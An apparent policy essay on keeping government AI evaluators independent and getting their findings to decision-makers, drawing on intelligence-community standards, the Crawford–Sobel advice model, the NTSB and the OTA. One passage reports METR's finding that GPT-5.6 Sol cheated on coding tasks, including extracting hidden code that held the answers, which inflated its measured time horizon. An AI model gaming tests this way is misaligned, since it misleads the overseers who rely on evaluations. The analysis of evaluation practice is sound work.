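AISI's influence on developers, such as the repairs to GPT-5, is much better documented than its influence on ministers. Transformer says AISI appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. It cites the institute's partnerships and well-connected staff, but doesn't name a British government decision that changed because of an AISI finding.

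Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its success came from early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. He is not a neutral judge, and these causes are difficult to separate because money pays for staff, and good staff produce results that developers want. Talent alone does not seem to be enough. The much smaller American centre has less influence, though Transformer describes it as having some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. A lack of access can't fully explain the difference either, because the centre also tested Mythos Preview with some safeguards off.

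The American centre may soon provide a test of whether closeness to policymakers matters. Some of its staff reportedly now answer to the White House, while its budget has barely changed. If its findings start to affect decisions before Congress gives it more money, closeness is probably the reason. AISI's move to the Prime Minister's office will be harder to interpret because the government has also promised it another £120 million. If Congress instead raised the American centre's budget without changing its reporting lines, that would test whether money matters.

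Researchers could test whether results matter more than status by comparing how developers respond when different testers report similar flaws. If a company fixes a flaw as quickly when Apollo Research reports it as when AISI does, AISI's connections probably make little difference to developers. The comparison would need a record of who reported each flaw, how serious it was and when the developer fixed it, and developers currently publish only part of this.

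AISI's lack of power may also be an advantage. By May 2026 it had tested Mythos and the Commission had not, even though the Commission represented a much larger market and would be able to fine developers in three months. Anthropic may have preferred a tester that couldn't punish it, but it may equally have trusted AISI's security and expertise more, or valued Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States. Fear of enforcement was probably not the main obstacle if developers start giving the AI Office early access once it has secure test environments, but it probably was if they still wait for a formal demand from Brussels while sharing models early with AISI.

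## Which rules keep an evaluator's findings honest?

The main British, American and European testing bodies all work inside a government, and probably will for years. Rules written in advance can still limit how far ministers, managers and developers can interfere with findings. Eight such rules are worth having, although a determined official or company could get around each of them.

### Protecting the director, the budget and the staff

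A fixed term protects an evaluator's director only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. The US labour statistics commissioner had a fixed term without that protection, and she was dismissed in 2025. A single six-year term would be better than two three-year terms, because a director who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it.

A government can get round such a law without breaking it. It can leave the post empty or appoint an acting head, who has no protected term. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that President Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that an acting director of national intelligence is "less shackled". A government can also withdraw the security clearance that a director needs to see classified tests. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under both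 Biden and Trump, writes that American officials can revoke a clearance almost at will, because an agency head may ignore the panel that hears appeals. She would make the panel's findings binding, and would require advance written notice before anyone removes the official who hears analysts' complaints. An evaluator's director could have the same protection. Notice would give legislators time to ask for the reason, though it wouldn't prevent the dismissal.

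Multi-year funding stops a minister from responding to an unwelcome report by cutting the evaluator's next budget. The minister can still add duties without new money, or let the evaluator's access to models lapse, which would leave it with nothing to test. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, therefore want developers to promise several years of both money and model access in the same agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. Their plan relies partly on developers' money, but a public body could adopt only the commitment on access. Multi-year funding also means that legislators can't quickly cut funding for an evaluator that does poor work.

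Staff can also have conflicts of interest. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left a developer may be too kind to it or too harsh. The usual remedies are a waiting period before testers can join a company whose models they have tested, and a ban on testing a former employer's models. People can avoid the waiting period by joining a consultancy or investor that depends on the developer, so the rule also has to cover shares, paid advice and indirect employers.

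A very strict rule could do more harm than good, because many of the people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a year without pay would deter most of them from public service. Nguyen and colleagues would combine conflict-of-interest rules with stable careers and with scholarships in return for public service, so that fewer testers see the job as a step towards working for a developer.

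### Fixing the test plan before the score

A test plan written in advance stops anyone from changing the rules to suit the score, but it has to be specific. A promise to "assess cyber capabilities" would fit almost any test. Outsiders also have to be able to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. Publishing it early would allow that, but it would also let a developer train the model on the tasks. The evaluator could instead leave a sealed copy with an auditor, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if the text changed.

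No plan covers everything a model might do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit research group, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended almost entirely on one scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

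GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Only honest solutions show ability |
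| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are typical |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported | A loophole is as good as a solution |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, a result of 11.3 hours would make the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Mythos. At 270 hours, the model could do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks full-time. That figure is far longer than any task in the test, because METR has little information about where a model would start to fail when it passes most of the longest tasks.

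Each way of handling cheating attempts suits a different question. Counting them as failures makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Someone worried about hacking might prefer to count them as successes, since finding a flaw in a test is itself a skill. Leaving the attempts out is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide.

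If a government had set a limit of 50 hours, the whole interval under METR's usual rule would fall below it, while both other estimates would be above it. An evaluator that published only the usual rule's estimate of 11.3 hours would have decided whether the model exceeded the limit through a choice that readers couldn't see. METR published all three estimates and said none was robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. Readers can see that this conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures, and discount it if they wish.

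METR's usual rule was in place before the test, so nobody can fairly accuse METR of choosing the lowest number to please OpenAI. A public evaluator could also keep the planned rule for its main figure, report what the alternatives would have given, and explain any change to the plan.

### What a developer may correct

The same report shows how much power a developer can have over a private tester. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it, as they did an earlier METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

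Developers need a chance to review findings before publication. They know their models better than any tester, and can point out that an evaluator used the wrong settings or is about to publish a trade secret. They should be able to raise these problems without being able to change the conclusions. A company can get around this limit by calling a conclusion a factual error or claiming that the evidence for it is confidential. It can also delay publication by taking a long time to reply. To prevent this, the evaluator could give the developer ten working days to comment in writing, make the final decision itself, and publish any objection it rejects.

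Disputes over publishing findings are likely to become a bigger problem now that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed, in September 2026, to place independent evaluators inside their companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that such disputes already threaten those evaluators' independence.

### Publishing on time, and without a recommendation

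A right to publish does little to stop findings from being withheld unless it comes with a deadline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the release dates of its jobs figures long in advance, so people would notice if a report did not appear. Model testing is less regular, but a deadline could run from the day the evaluator gets access to a model or the day the developer releases it. A deadline that ran from the completion of the report would not prevent delay, because a manager could keep the report in draft indefinitely.

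The evaluator should also keep a public list of the tests it has started. This would have let outsiders see which reports were missing after the reported halt at the American centre in 2026. A manager could still publish an empty report, so the rule has to specify the minimum contents, such as the model's version, the scores and the margins of error. If a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, the developer may need extra time to fix it, but that extension should have an end date too.

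Findings are also easier to defend when they come without a recommendation. If an evaluator advises against releasing a model, everyone who wants the release has a reason to attack its tests, and the evaluator has a reason to defend them beyond what the evidence supports. Kalkar and colleagues propose that private verifiers issue their findings, favourable or not, and record the basis for each, but leave others to decide which risks call for government action. METR did something similar when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of a "Critical" threshold that OpenAI had defined.

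An evaluator can evade this rule through its choice of words, because calling a result "alarming" or "acceptable" can amount to a recommendation. Developers can also misapply a favourable finding by citing it for a later version of the model or a different use. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit each finding to the version and conditions the verifier tested.

### The standards American intelligence adopted after Iraq

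The last of the eight rules lets staff record their disagreement with a report. The public version can still omit a recorded dissent, as happened with the State Department's dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The dissent should therefore appear in every version that contains the main conclusion.

American intelligence agencies have had rules on dissent and other matters since Congress reformed them in 2004. One section of the reform law, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that analysis is timely, objective and independent of political considerations. That person must regularly review finished reports and may not help to write them. The reform law also created an ombudsman, to whom analysts can complain about bias or political pressure.

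The detailed standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has five main standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of good practice. Several of these rules would suit an AI evaluator:

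- Analysts must separate evidence from their own assumptions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong.
- Words for probability have fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent.
- A report must explain how its judgements differ from earlier ones on the same subject.
- Agencies must tell their readers about significant disagreements between analysts.
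- Analysts must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

ODNI checks compliance by grading a random sample of reports every year. Riehle (2025) explains in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that two graders score each report separately on a scale from 0 to 3, discuss their scores until they agree, and pass them to a third grader. They grade every rule of good practice except accuracy, which is too hard to judge, so an agency could get excellent marks even if its reports were repeatedly wrong.

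In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed the accuracy of 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers found that 25 had proved correct and three wrong, while eight were "not yet proved incorrect". But the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin and North Korea's invasion of the South. The reviewers also admitted that some judgements were vague enough to allow a wide margin of error. An AI evaluator could build a similarly good record by hedging its findings and never testing for the worst dangers.

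### Do the intelligence standards work?

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that graders can apply it consistently, that it captures good reasoning, and that good reasoning makes judgements more accurate. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested the first assumption by asking 15 people to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. It measured reliability, meaning how closely graders agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 is poor. A single grader's scores had a reliability of 0.37. The average of three graders reached 0.61, just inside the range that counts as good, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90.

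The graders were humanities postgraduates with two hours of training. Experienced officers might agree with each other more often, but real reports are harder to judge than invented ones. The experiment supports ODNI's practice of using three graders, and an AI evaluator should be wary of letting one colleague sign off a report.

There is less evidence for the other two assumptions. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said that reviews showed steady improvement against the standards. The agency had been teaching its analysts to meet them, so Riehle asks whether the higher grades meant more successful analysis. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) questions the grading method and notes that the document describing it did not seem to be public. Curlee and Feinberg think the directive helped modestly, mainly by making different agencies' reports easier for readers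 to compare. On this evidence, the standards probably make reasoning easier to check, but nobody has shown that they make it more accurate.

The standards have done little to restrain leaders. Curlee recalls that in March 2005, before a call with the president, a general in Baghdad changed "minimal progress" to "progress" on her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks. No rule about how analysts should write would have stopped him. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to retract or revise 19 reports, citing objectivity. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, by a former intelligence officer, argues that the three reports the CIA released contain no fundamental flaws. Outsiders can't judge the other 16. Curlee would require a written reason for any such withdrawal, notice to Congress and the preservation of dissents. An AI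 evaluator could adopt all three requirements.

The ombudsman is also in a weak position. Under the directive, the ombudsman works independently and keeps complaints confidential, but reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. Curlee calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", which is a little unfair because the ombudsman can also deal with pressure from lower managers. But according to Curlee and Feinberg, acting director of national intelligence Bill Pulte dismissed the head of mission integration in 2026. That person was apparently the ombudsman's boss. Curlee would let the ombudsman report directly to the congressional oversight committees.

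In December 2025 Congress reduced the information it receives about the system. It repealed the yearly briefings on the reviews of finished reports, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and a separate yearly report on analysts' complaints will lapse in December 2027. Congress also added an annual survey of analysts about objectivity. *Senate Report 119-51* describes an earlier version that would have required the agencies to send Congress the results, but the provision now in the code doesn't require this.

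Surveys can reveal pressure that produces no formal complaint. Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, which relays a report in *The Atlantic*, describes an unpublished survey by the CIA's ombudsman. More analysts than before thought that political pressure was affecting objectivity, though most were satisfied with their immediate managers. The CIA replied that it was committed to independent analysis. An AI evaluator could survey its staff in the same way and publish the results without revealing secrets about any model.

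### What can stay secret

Some test results, such as the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards, would help attackers if published before the developer fixes the weakness. Even Londoño (2026), who wants the test criteria made public, accepts in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the government should withhold such details.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, a confidential report to the developer and a classified account of dangerous capabilities. Suppose an evaluator gets past a model's safeguards against biological weapons in 60 of 100 attempts. The public would see that number, its margin of error and a rating. The developer would also get the 60 successful prompts, so it could fix the fault. The classified account would explain what the model then revealed and which known groups could use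 that information. Nguyen and colleagues want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

The public level is the easiest to abuse. A rating such as "moderate" can cover very different results, so the evaluator should also publish the score unless it would help an attacker. An official can also classify a result because it embarrasses a minister or a favoured company. The evaluator has a similar reason to withhold a result that shows it missed something in an earlier test.

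Neither Londoño nor Nguyen and colleagues say who should check for this. A committee of legislators with security clearances could do it, since it doesn't answer to the minister concerned, but its members have little time and may not understand the tests. In Britain, the Prime Minister must also clear the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports before it can publish them. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, and he did not clear it until after the December election. That requirement is a particular concern for AISI, which is moving to the Prime Minister's office.

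A technical reviewer with a security clearance, appointed by such a committee and reporting to it, would probably do better. Officials would have to tell the reviewer in writing how each withheld detail could help an attacker and when the secrecy should end, for example once the developer has fixed the flaw. The reviewer would read all three versions and could say publicly that the rating did not match the classified evidence, without revealing that evidence. A government could still refuse to show the reviewer the annex, but the reviewer could make the refusal public.

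The reviewer should also check what the government chooses to declassify. In July 2026 the White House released selected intelligence to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies' joint assessment had found otherwise. Curlee reports that one CIA note in the release had no date, author or description of its sources. Officials could likewise release one reassuring AI test score and withhold many worrying ones from the same classified annex. If they declassify any score from a test, the reviewer should be free to say whether the rest of the results support it.

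## How do findings reach the people who decide?

Rules like these can keep an evaluator honest, but they can't make a minister use its findings. An evaluator that stands apart from policymakers is harder to pressure, but it is also less likely to know what they will have to decide next month. Suppose a finance ministry wants to know which banking software a new model could break into, while the evaluator has spent the past few weeks testing the model on chemistry. Even an excellent chemistry report won't help the ministry. Regular contact would have brought up the banking question earlier, but it would also have shown the evaluator which answer the ministry hoped to hear.

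### Kent, Gates and Betts on distance

American intelligence officers have argued about this trade-off since the 1940s. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, led a division of a wartime research unit that moved to the State Department in 1945. The department then split the analysts among its regional policy bureaus, and Kent resigned. His book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) argues against such arrangements.

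According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought good management could fix several of the problems that arise when analysts work for policymakers, such as bosses who waste analysts' time on trivial questions. But he saw no such cure for slanted analysis. He reasoned that hard questions are easy to get wrong even when nobody minds what the answer is, and that an analyst whose boss has a "line" has to worry about that line too. Kent therefore wanted analysts to work in a separate organisation, where they could compare policies if officials asked but shouldn't choose among them.

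But Kent didn't want analysts to be isolated. He considered intelligence useless if officials ignored it, and he conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. His compromise was to separate the organisations and then try everything to keep them in contact. He became more cautious later in his career. Davis, who served under him at the CIA, reports that he warned that analysts who "go downtown" would begin to serve "power rather than truth".

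The CIA's influence changed greatly from one president to the next, while its formal separation from policymakers stayed the same. Under President Eisenhower, the National Security Council met regularly and its briefing books took account of intelligence estimates, so officials had a reason to read the estimates. Kennedy made decisions less formally, and the analysts' work often arrived too late. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger disliked the agency's analysis and increasingly bypassed it. Each president's working habits therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the agency's formal separation.

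Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, thought the agency had become too detached. He had worked on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and remarked that CIA analysts knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted each assessment to explain what it meant for American policy, and analysts to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Many analysts resisted, and some quoted Kent in their defence. But over the decade the agency wrote many more short papers at officials' request and briefed them more often in person.

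Gates's view still has supporters. In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, Brown (2020) asks whether Kent's emphasis on academic objectivity reduced the influence of intelligence. fp21, a group that wants to reform US foreign policymaking, points to decades of reviews that recommended closer collaboration.

Gates's own career illustrates the risk of being close to policymakers. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that when he was the nominee for CIA director in 1991, several analysts accused him of stifling dissent and distorting estimates on subjects such as Nicaragua and Soviet support for terrorism. He had also approved a disputed 1985 estimate on Soviet influence in Iran, which encouraged President Reagan to sell weapons to the Iranian government. Gates denied the accusations and said the estimate's errors were honest mistakes.

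Gates became director anyway, and on 16 March 1992 he spoke to his staff about politicisation. In the speech, *Guarding Against Politicization* (Gates, 1992), he acknowledged that even the perception of tainted analysis troubled the agency. According to *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015), he warned that politicisation could mean a shift in emphasis or fewer ways to express an alternative view. He asked managers to encourage dissent and wanted fewer layers of review. These remedies dealt with pressure from managers inside the agency and wouldn't have moved analysts any further from policymakers. Kent's separation does nothing to prevent that internal pressure.

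Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to weigh the two dangers in his book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). He agreed with Kent that policy preferences must never determine an analyst's judgement, but he thought a mild kind of politicisation was useful if it meant presenting honest analysis in a way that addressed policymakers' concerns. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing the book for a CIA journal, reports Betts's view that failures are more common among the users of intelligence than among its producers. Analysts with unwelcome news may therefore have to insist that officials hear it, which Betts calls "grabbing the lapels".

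A friend of Betts who had helped manage the national estimates wrote another review, in The American Interest (2007). He agreed that irrelevance was the bigger problem. In his experience, analysts were penalised heavily for appearing politicised and not at all for being irrelevant, so they often wrote about safe questions that nobody was asking.

This claim is plausible but hard to verify. Historians study the ignored warnings that came true, such as those before a surprise attack, and rarely count the ones that officials were right to ignore. Famous cases therefore tend to make ignoring warnings look more harmful than it is.

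Betts's own advice has changed somewhat. In 2007 he opposed a fixed term for the director of national intelligence, because a president needs a director he gets on with. In August 2025, after the dismissals at the National Intelligence Council, *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) included fixed terms among the possible remedies. Betts wrote that CIA analysts' traditional freedom from the demands of policy departments seemed to have disappeared. The shift makes sense, because a good relationship with the president is less useful, and protection more useful, when the president punishes bad news. The right distance between an AI evaluator and policymakers would also depend on who is in office, which is awkward for anyone writing a law that has to outlast several governments.

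Distance from policymakers doesn't remove the analysts' own preferences either. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) describes a dispute during the Vietnam War over whether North Vietnam was shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. CIA economists insisted that Cambodia's ruler wouldn't allow it, even as contrary evidence accumulated, and had to admit in 1970 that they were wrong. The agency's own history found that some of the economists had been determined not to give the military an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia. Nixon concluded that analysts sometimes slanted their reports on purpose, which gave him a reason to discount accurate reports as well.

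### The Crawford–Sobel model of advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes how much an adviser can communicate to a decision-maker with different aims. In the model, the adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't, and can say anything without proof or penalty.

In an example with an AI evaluator and a minister, the unknown could be how dangerous a model is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The minister chooses how strictly to restrict the model, also from 0 to 1, and wants the restriction to match the danger. The minister's loss is the square of the difference, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The evaluator has the same kind of loss but is more cautious, and wants every restriction to be stricter by an amount b. If b is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the evaluator wants a restriction of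 0.6.

If an evaluator wants the minister to think the danger is 0.1 higher than it is, it will report 0.6 when the danger is 0.5. Once the minister realizes this and subtracts 0.1, the evaluator will report 0.7 instead, so no exact number stays credible for long.

A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the evaluator says only "low", meaning a danger below 0.3, or "high", meaning a danger above 0.3. The minister then sets the restriction at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the evaluator wants a restriction of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. It prefers "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

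A third message would not be credible. For the evaluator to report honestly at each boundary, every range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. If the gap b is 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, because the second would have to be at least 1 wider than the first. The minister then learns nothing from what the evaluator says.

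| Gap in aims (b) | Most messages that can be credible | Where the ranges split | Typical error if the minister decides | Typical error if the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1 | No split | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The typical error is the root mean square distance between the actual restriction and the one the minister would have chosen with full knowledge. The last column shows that, at all these gaps, the minister would do better by letting the evaluator decide, a surprising result that the economist Wouter Dessein explored in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). This is a weak argument for giving an evaluator policy authority, because voters can't remove an evaluator whose idea of acceptable risk they reject, and a minister has no reliable way to measure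 b before giving up the decision.

The model implies that a minister will believe a separate body less if their aims differ, however good the body's tests are. Separation doesn't always increase this difference, since an evaluator inside a ministry that promotes AI may have aims further from the Prime Minister's than an independent body would. But a body that hires its own staff and sets its own priorities will probably develop its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and the rules that protect it from pressure also protect that view.

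Good news from a cautious evaluator is more informative than bad news. With b at 0.1, a report of "low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. An evaluator known for caution may therefore have the most influence when it says a model is fairly safe.

The model is too pessimistic in some ways. It covers a single conversation, whereas a real evaluator will advise the same minister again and has a reputation to protect. Many people also dislike lying. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang had volunteers play the adviser and the decision-maker. The advisers were more truthful, and the decision-makers more trusting, than the model predicts. They still communicated less as their interests diverged.

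### Evidence that a minister can check

The result changes if the adviser can withhold evidence but can't fake it, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. Suppose the evaluator has a test record that proves exactly how dangerous the model is. If the evaluator withholds it, a suspicious minister will assume the danger is as low as possible, because a cautious evaluator would have shown anything alarming. The evaluator therefore does better by showing the record whenever the danger is above zero, so the minister learns the truth however much their aims differ.

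This only works if the minister knows the record exists, which is another reason to publish a list of the tests an evaluator has started. Someone also has to be able to check the record, and they can check a test score but not a forecast of what criminals would do with the model. A separate evaluator will therefore lose the least influence if it concentrates on findings that can be checked.

Ministers usually can't check a technical record themselves, so they need staff who can read it and who don't work for the evaluator. Without such staff, a 200-page report is no more convincing than unsupported advice.

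### The duty to answer the National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other serious transport accidents. It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully separate in 1975 because the board might have to criticise the department. It cannot change safety rules and can only make recommendations to regulators, companies and others.

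When the board sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the law requires the secretary to give a formal written answer within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The answer must include a timetable if the department will adopt any of the recommendation, and reasons if it refuses. Both the recommendation and the answer are public, so the secretary can't reject a recommendation by ignoring it.

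By the board's own count, recipients have accepted a little over 80 per cent of its recommendations since 1967. The rate appears to be similar for the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department that must reply. Those rates are impressive for a body that can't give orders, but the duty to reply may not be the main reason for them. Many other recipients, such as airlines and state governments, have no such duty and still accept most of what the board recommends. The recommendations they receive may be cheaper or easier to carry out, so this comparison can't show how much the duty matters.

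The rate also makes the board look slightly more effective than it is, because the board itself decides whether a response is acceptable and can count an alternative measure as a success. The board can also raise the rate by avoiding recommendations that the recipient is sure to reject.

Officials with a duty to answer must explain themselves, but a recommendation can go unaccepted for years while they give the same explanation. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, the board called for technology to stop trains automatically. Regulators and railways objected to the cost for decades. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

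An AI evaluator would have a harder job than the board, because it usually has to persuade people that something could go wrong before it does. The board investigates after an accident, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants action.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no such right to an answer. Congress created it in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions to its members. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office mostly studied subjects that congressional committees had asked about, and it produced about 750 reports and other studies before it closed in 1995.

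Some of the office's reports clearly mattered. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defense secretary. Carter thought the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles was too remote to guide policy. The Reagan administration was then promoting such a defense, and the Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office refused.

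The office usually listed options without recommending one. Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that it learned to be neutral because it depended on members of both parties. It worked directly for politicians, but they disagreed with each other, so pleasing one side would have been dangerous. This is evidence against the idea that analysts need distance from politicians to be objective.

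Neutrality also left the office with few passionate defenders. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, so closing it offered a small but visible saving. Some Republicans had thought since the missile defence dispute that it leaned towards the Democrats, and members of both parties complained that its larger studies took up to two years, often longer than the debate they were meant to inform. Amo Houghton, a Republican, persuaded the House to support continuing some of its work, but the final budget removed its funding.

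The Congressional Budget Office survived the same Congress, although it had also annoyed politicians of both parties. One likely reason is that Congress's rules call for a cost estimate from the office on almost every bill a committee approves. Members could do without a study of missile defence, but closing the budget office would have disrupted their daily work. The comparison is only suggestive, because the budget office was also larger and had a clearer job.

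### Briefings and required tests

Regular briefings are the simplest way to reach a decision-maker. The official can ask what a score means, and the evaluator learns which decisions are coming. Jade Leung provides such a channel in Britain, where she works both at AISI and as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. But briefings leave little public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator softened a finding or the official ignored it. They also work only if the official is willing to listen. President Bush's daily intelligence briefing on 6 August 2001 included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", but it led to no major new action before the attacks of 11 September. The item gave no date or target, so it is hard to say what he should have done.

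A government can bar developers from releasing a model until the evaluator has tested it and reported the results, but leave the decision about release to someone else. American environmental law works similarly. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A court can stop a project if the agency skipped the study, but it can't make the agency choose the least harmful option.

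That law also shows how such a requirement can cause delays. Between 2010 and 2018, a full environmental study took four and a half years on average, partly because agencies wrote very long documents to protect themselves against lawsuits. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. An AI evaluator facing lawsuits from developers or campaigners might also test everything a judge could ask about, whether or not the tests were useful.

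If testing were required, a staff shortage at the evaluator would also delay the whole industry. Suppose an evaluator has three teams, and each team needs four weeks to test a model. They can test 39 models a year. If 45 models need a test each year, six will still be waiting at the end of the first year and twelve at the end of the second. The evaluator would then be under pressure to shorten its tests, and even developers with safe models would have good reason to complain.

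Politicians can also skip a required step. In May 2017 the House of Representatives passed a health insurance bill before the Congressional Budget Office had finished estimating the effects of the final version. Three weeks later, the office projected that 23 million more people would be uninsured by 2026 under the bill. The estimate still had some use because the Senate had not yet voted.

### Who has to listen to an AI evaluator?

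In the United States, no official has a legal duty to respond to the evaluation centre's findings. In May 2026 IFP described briefings on advanced AI as infrequent and usually "high-level and sanitized". It blamed a lack of expert staff more than a wish to hide anything. Some important questions went unanswered for lack of resources, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

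When Mythos arrived, there was no established route from the testers to the officials who needed the results, so better test scores wouldn't have solved the problems that followed. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the model. The evaluation centre's tests then seem to have had little effect on the restriction of Mythos and Fable.

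IFP thinks more money would help. Its plan for an $84 million centre includes $10.2 million a year for sharing findings, working on standards and dealing with industry. A $26 million version could only hold meetings twice a year and maintain basic contacts with companies. But more money would mainly increase the supply of findings, without obliging anyone to read them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written when the centre was still called CAISI, proposes a law making the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing, contact the national security adviser directly, call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees, and issue emergency warnings through the channels used for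 terrorism.

The proposal would give the centre access to the president but keep it in the Commerce Department, so the president's staff would not control it. This is close to Kent's compromise. The arrangement might also have brought the centre into the discussions about Mythos earlier.

The power to call meetings goes further than Kent would have liked. A director who summons cabinet members to discuss a model in effect tells them that it needs a response, and may find it hard to report later that the danger was smaller than it seemed. The proposal also doesn't protect the director from dismissal, so a president who tired of the warnings could appoint someone else. It would be safer to let the director send a warning and let the national security adviser decide whether to meet.

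Frequent emergency warnings would lose their effect, particularly if officials thought the centre was more cautious than they were. Based on the Crawford–Sobel model, the warnings would probably carry more weight if they came with test results that another agency could check. The National Security Agency could check results on cyberattacks, since it already runs its own classified tests. The centre and the White House could also agree in advance what score would justify an emergency warning.

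A direct line to policymakers would be more useful if they had a duty to answer, but the deadline would need to be shorter than the one in the transport rules. Ninety days is too long for a model that may be on sale within weeks, and it is three times the longest period of early access under the June executive order. The two weeks that the EU AI Office has to decide on an alert from its scientific panel would be closer to the right deadline.

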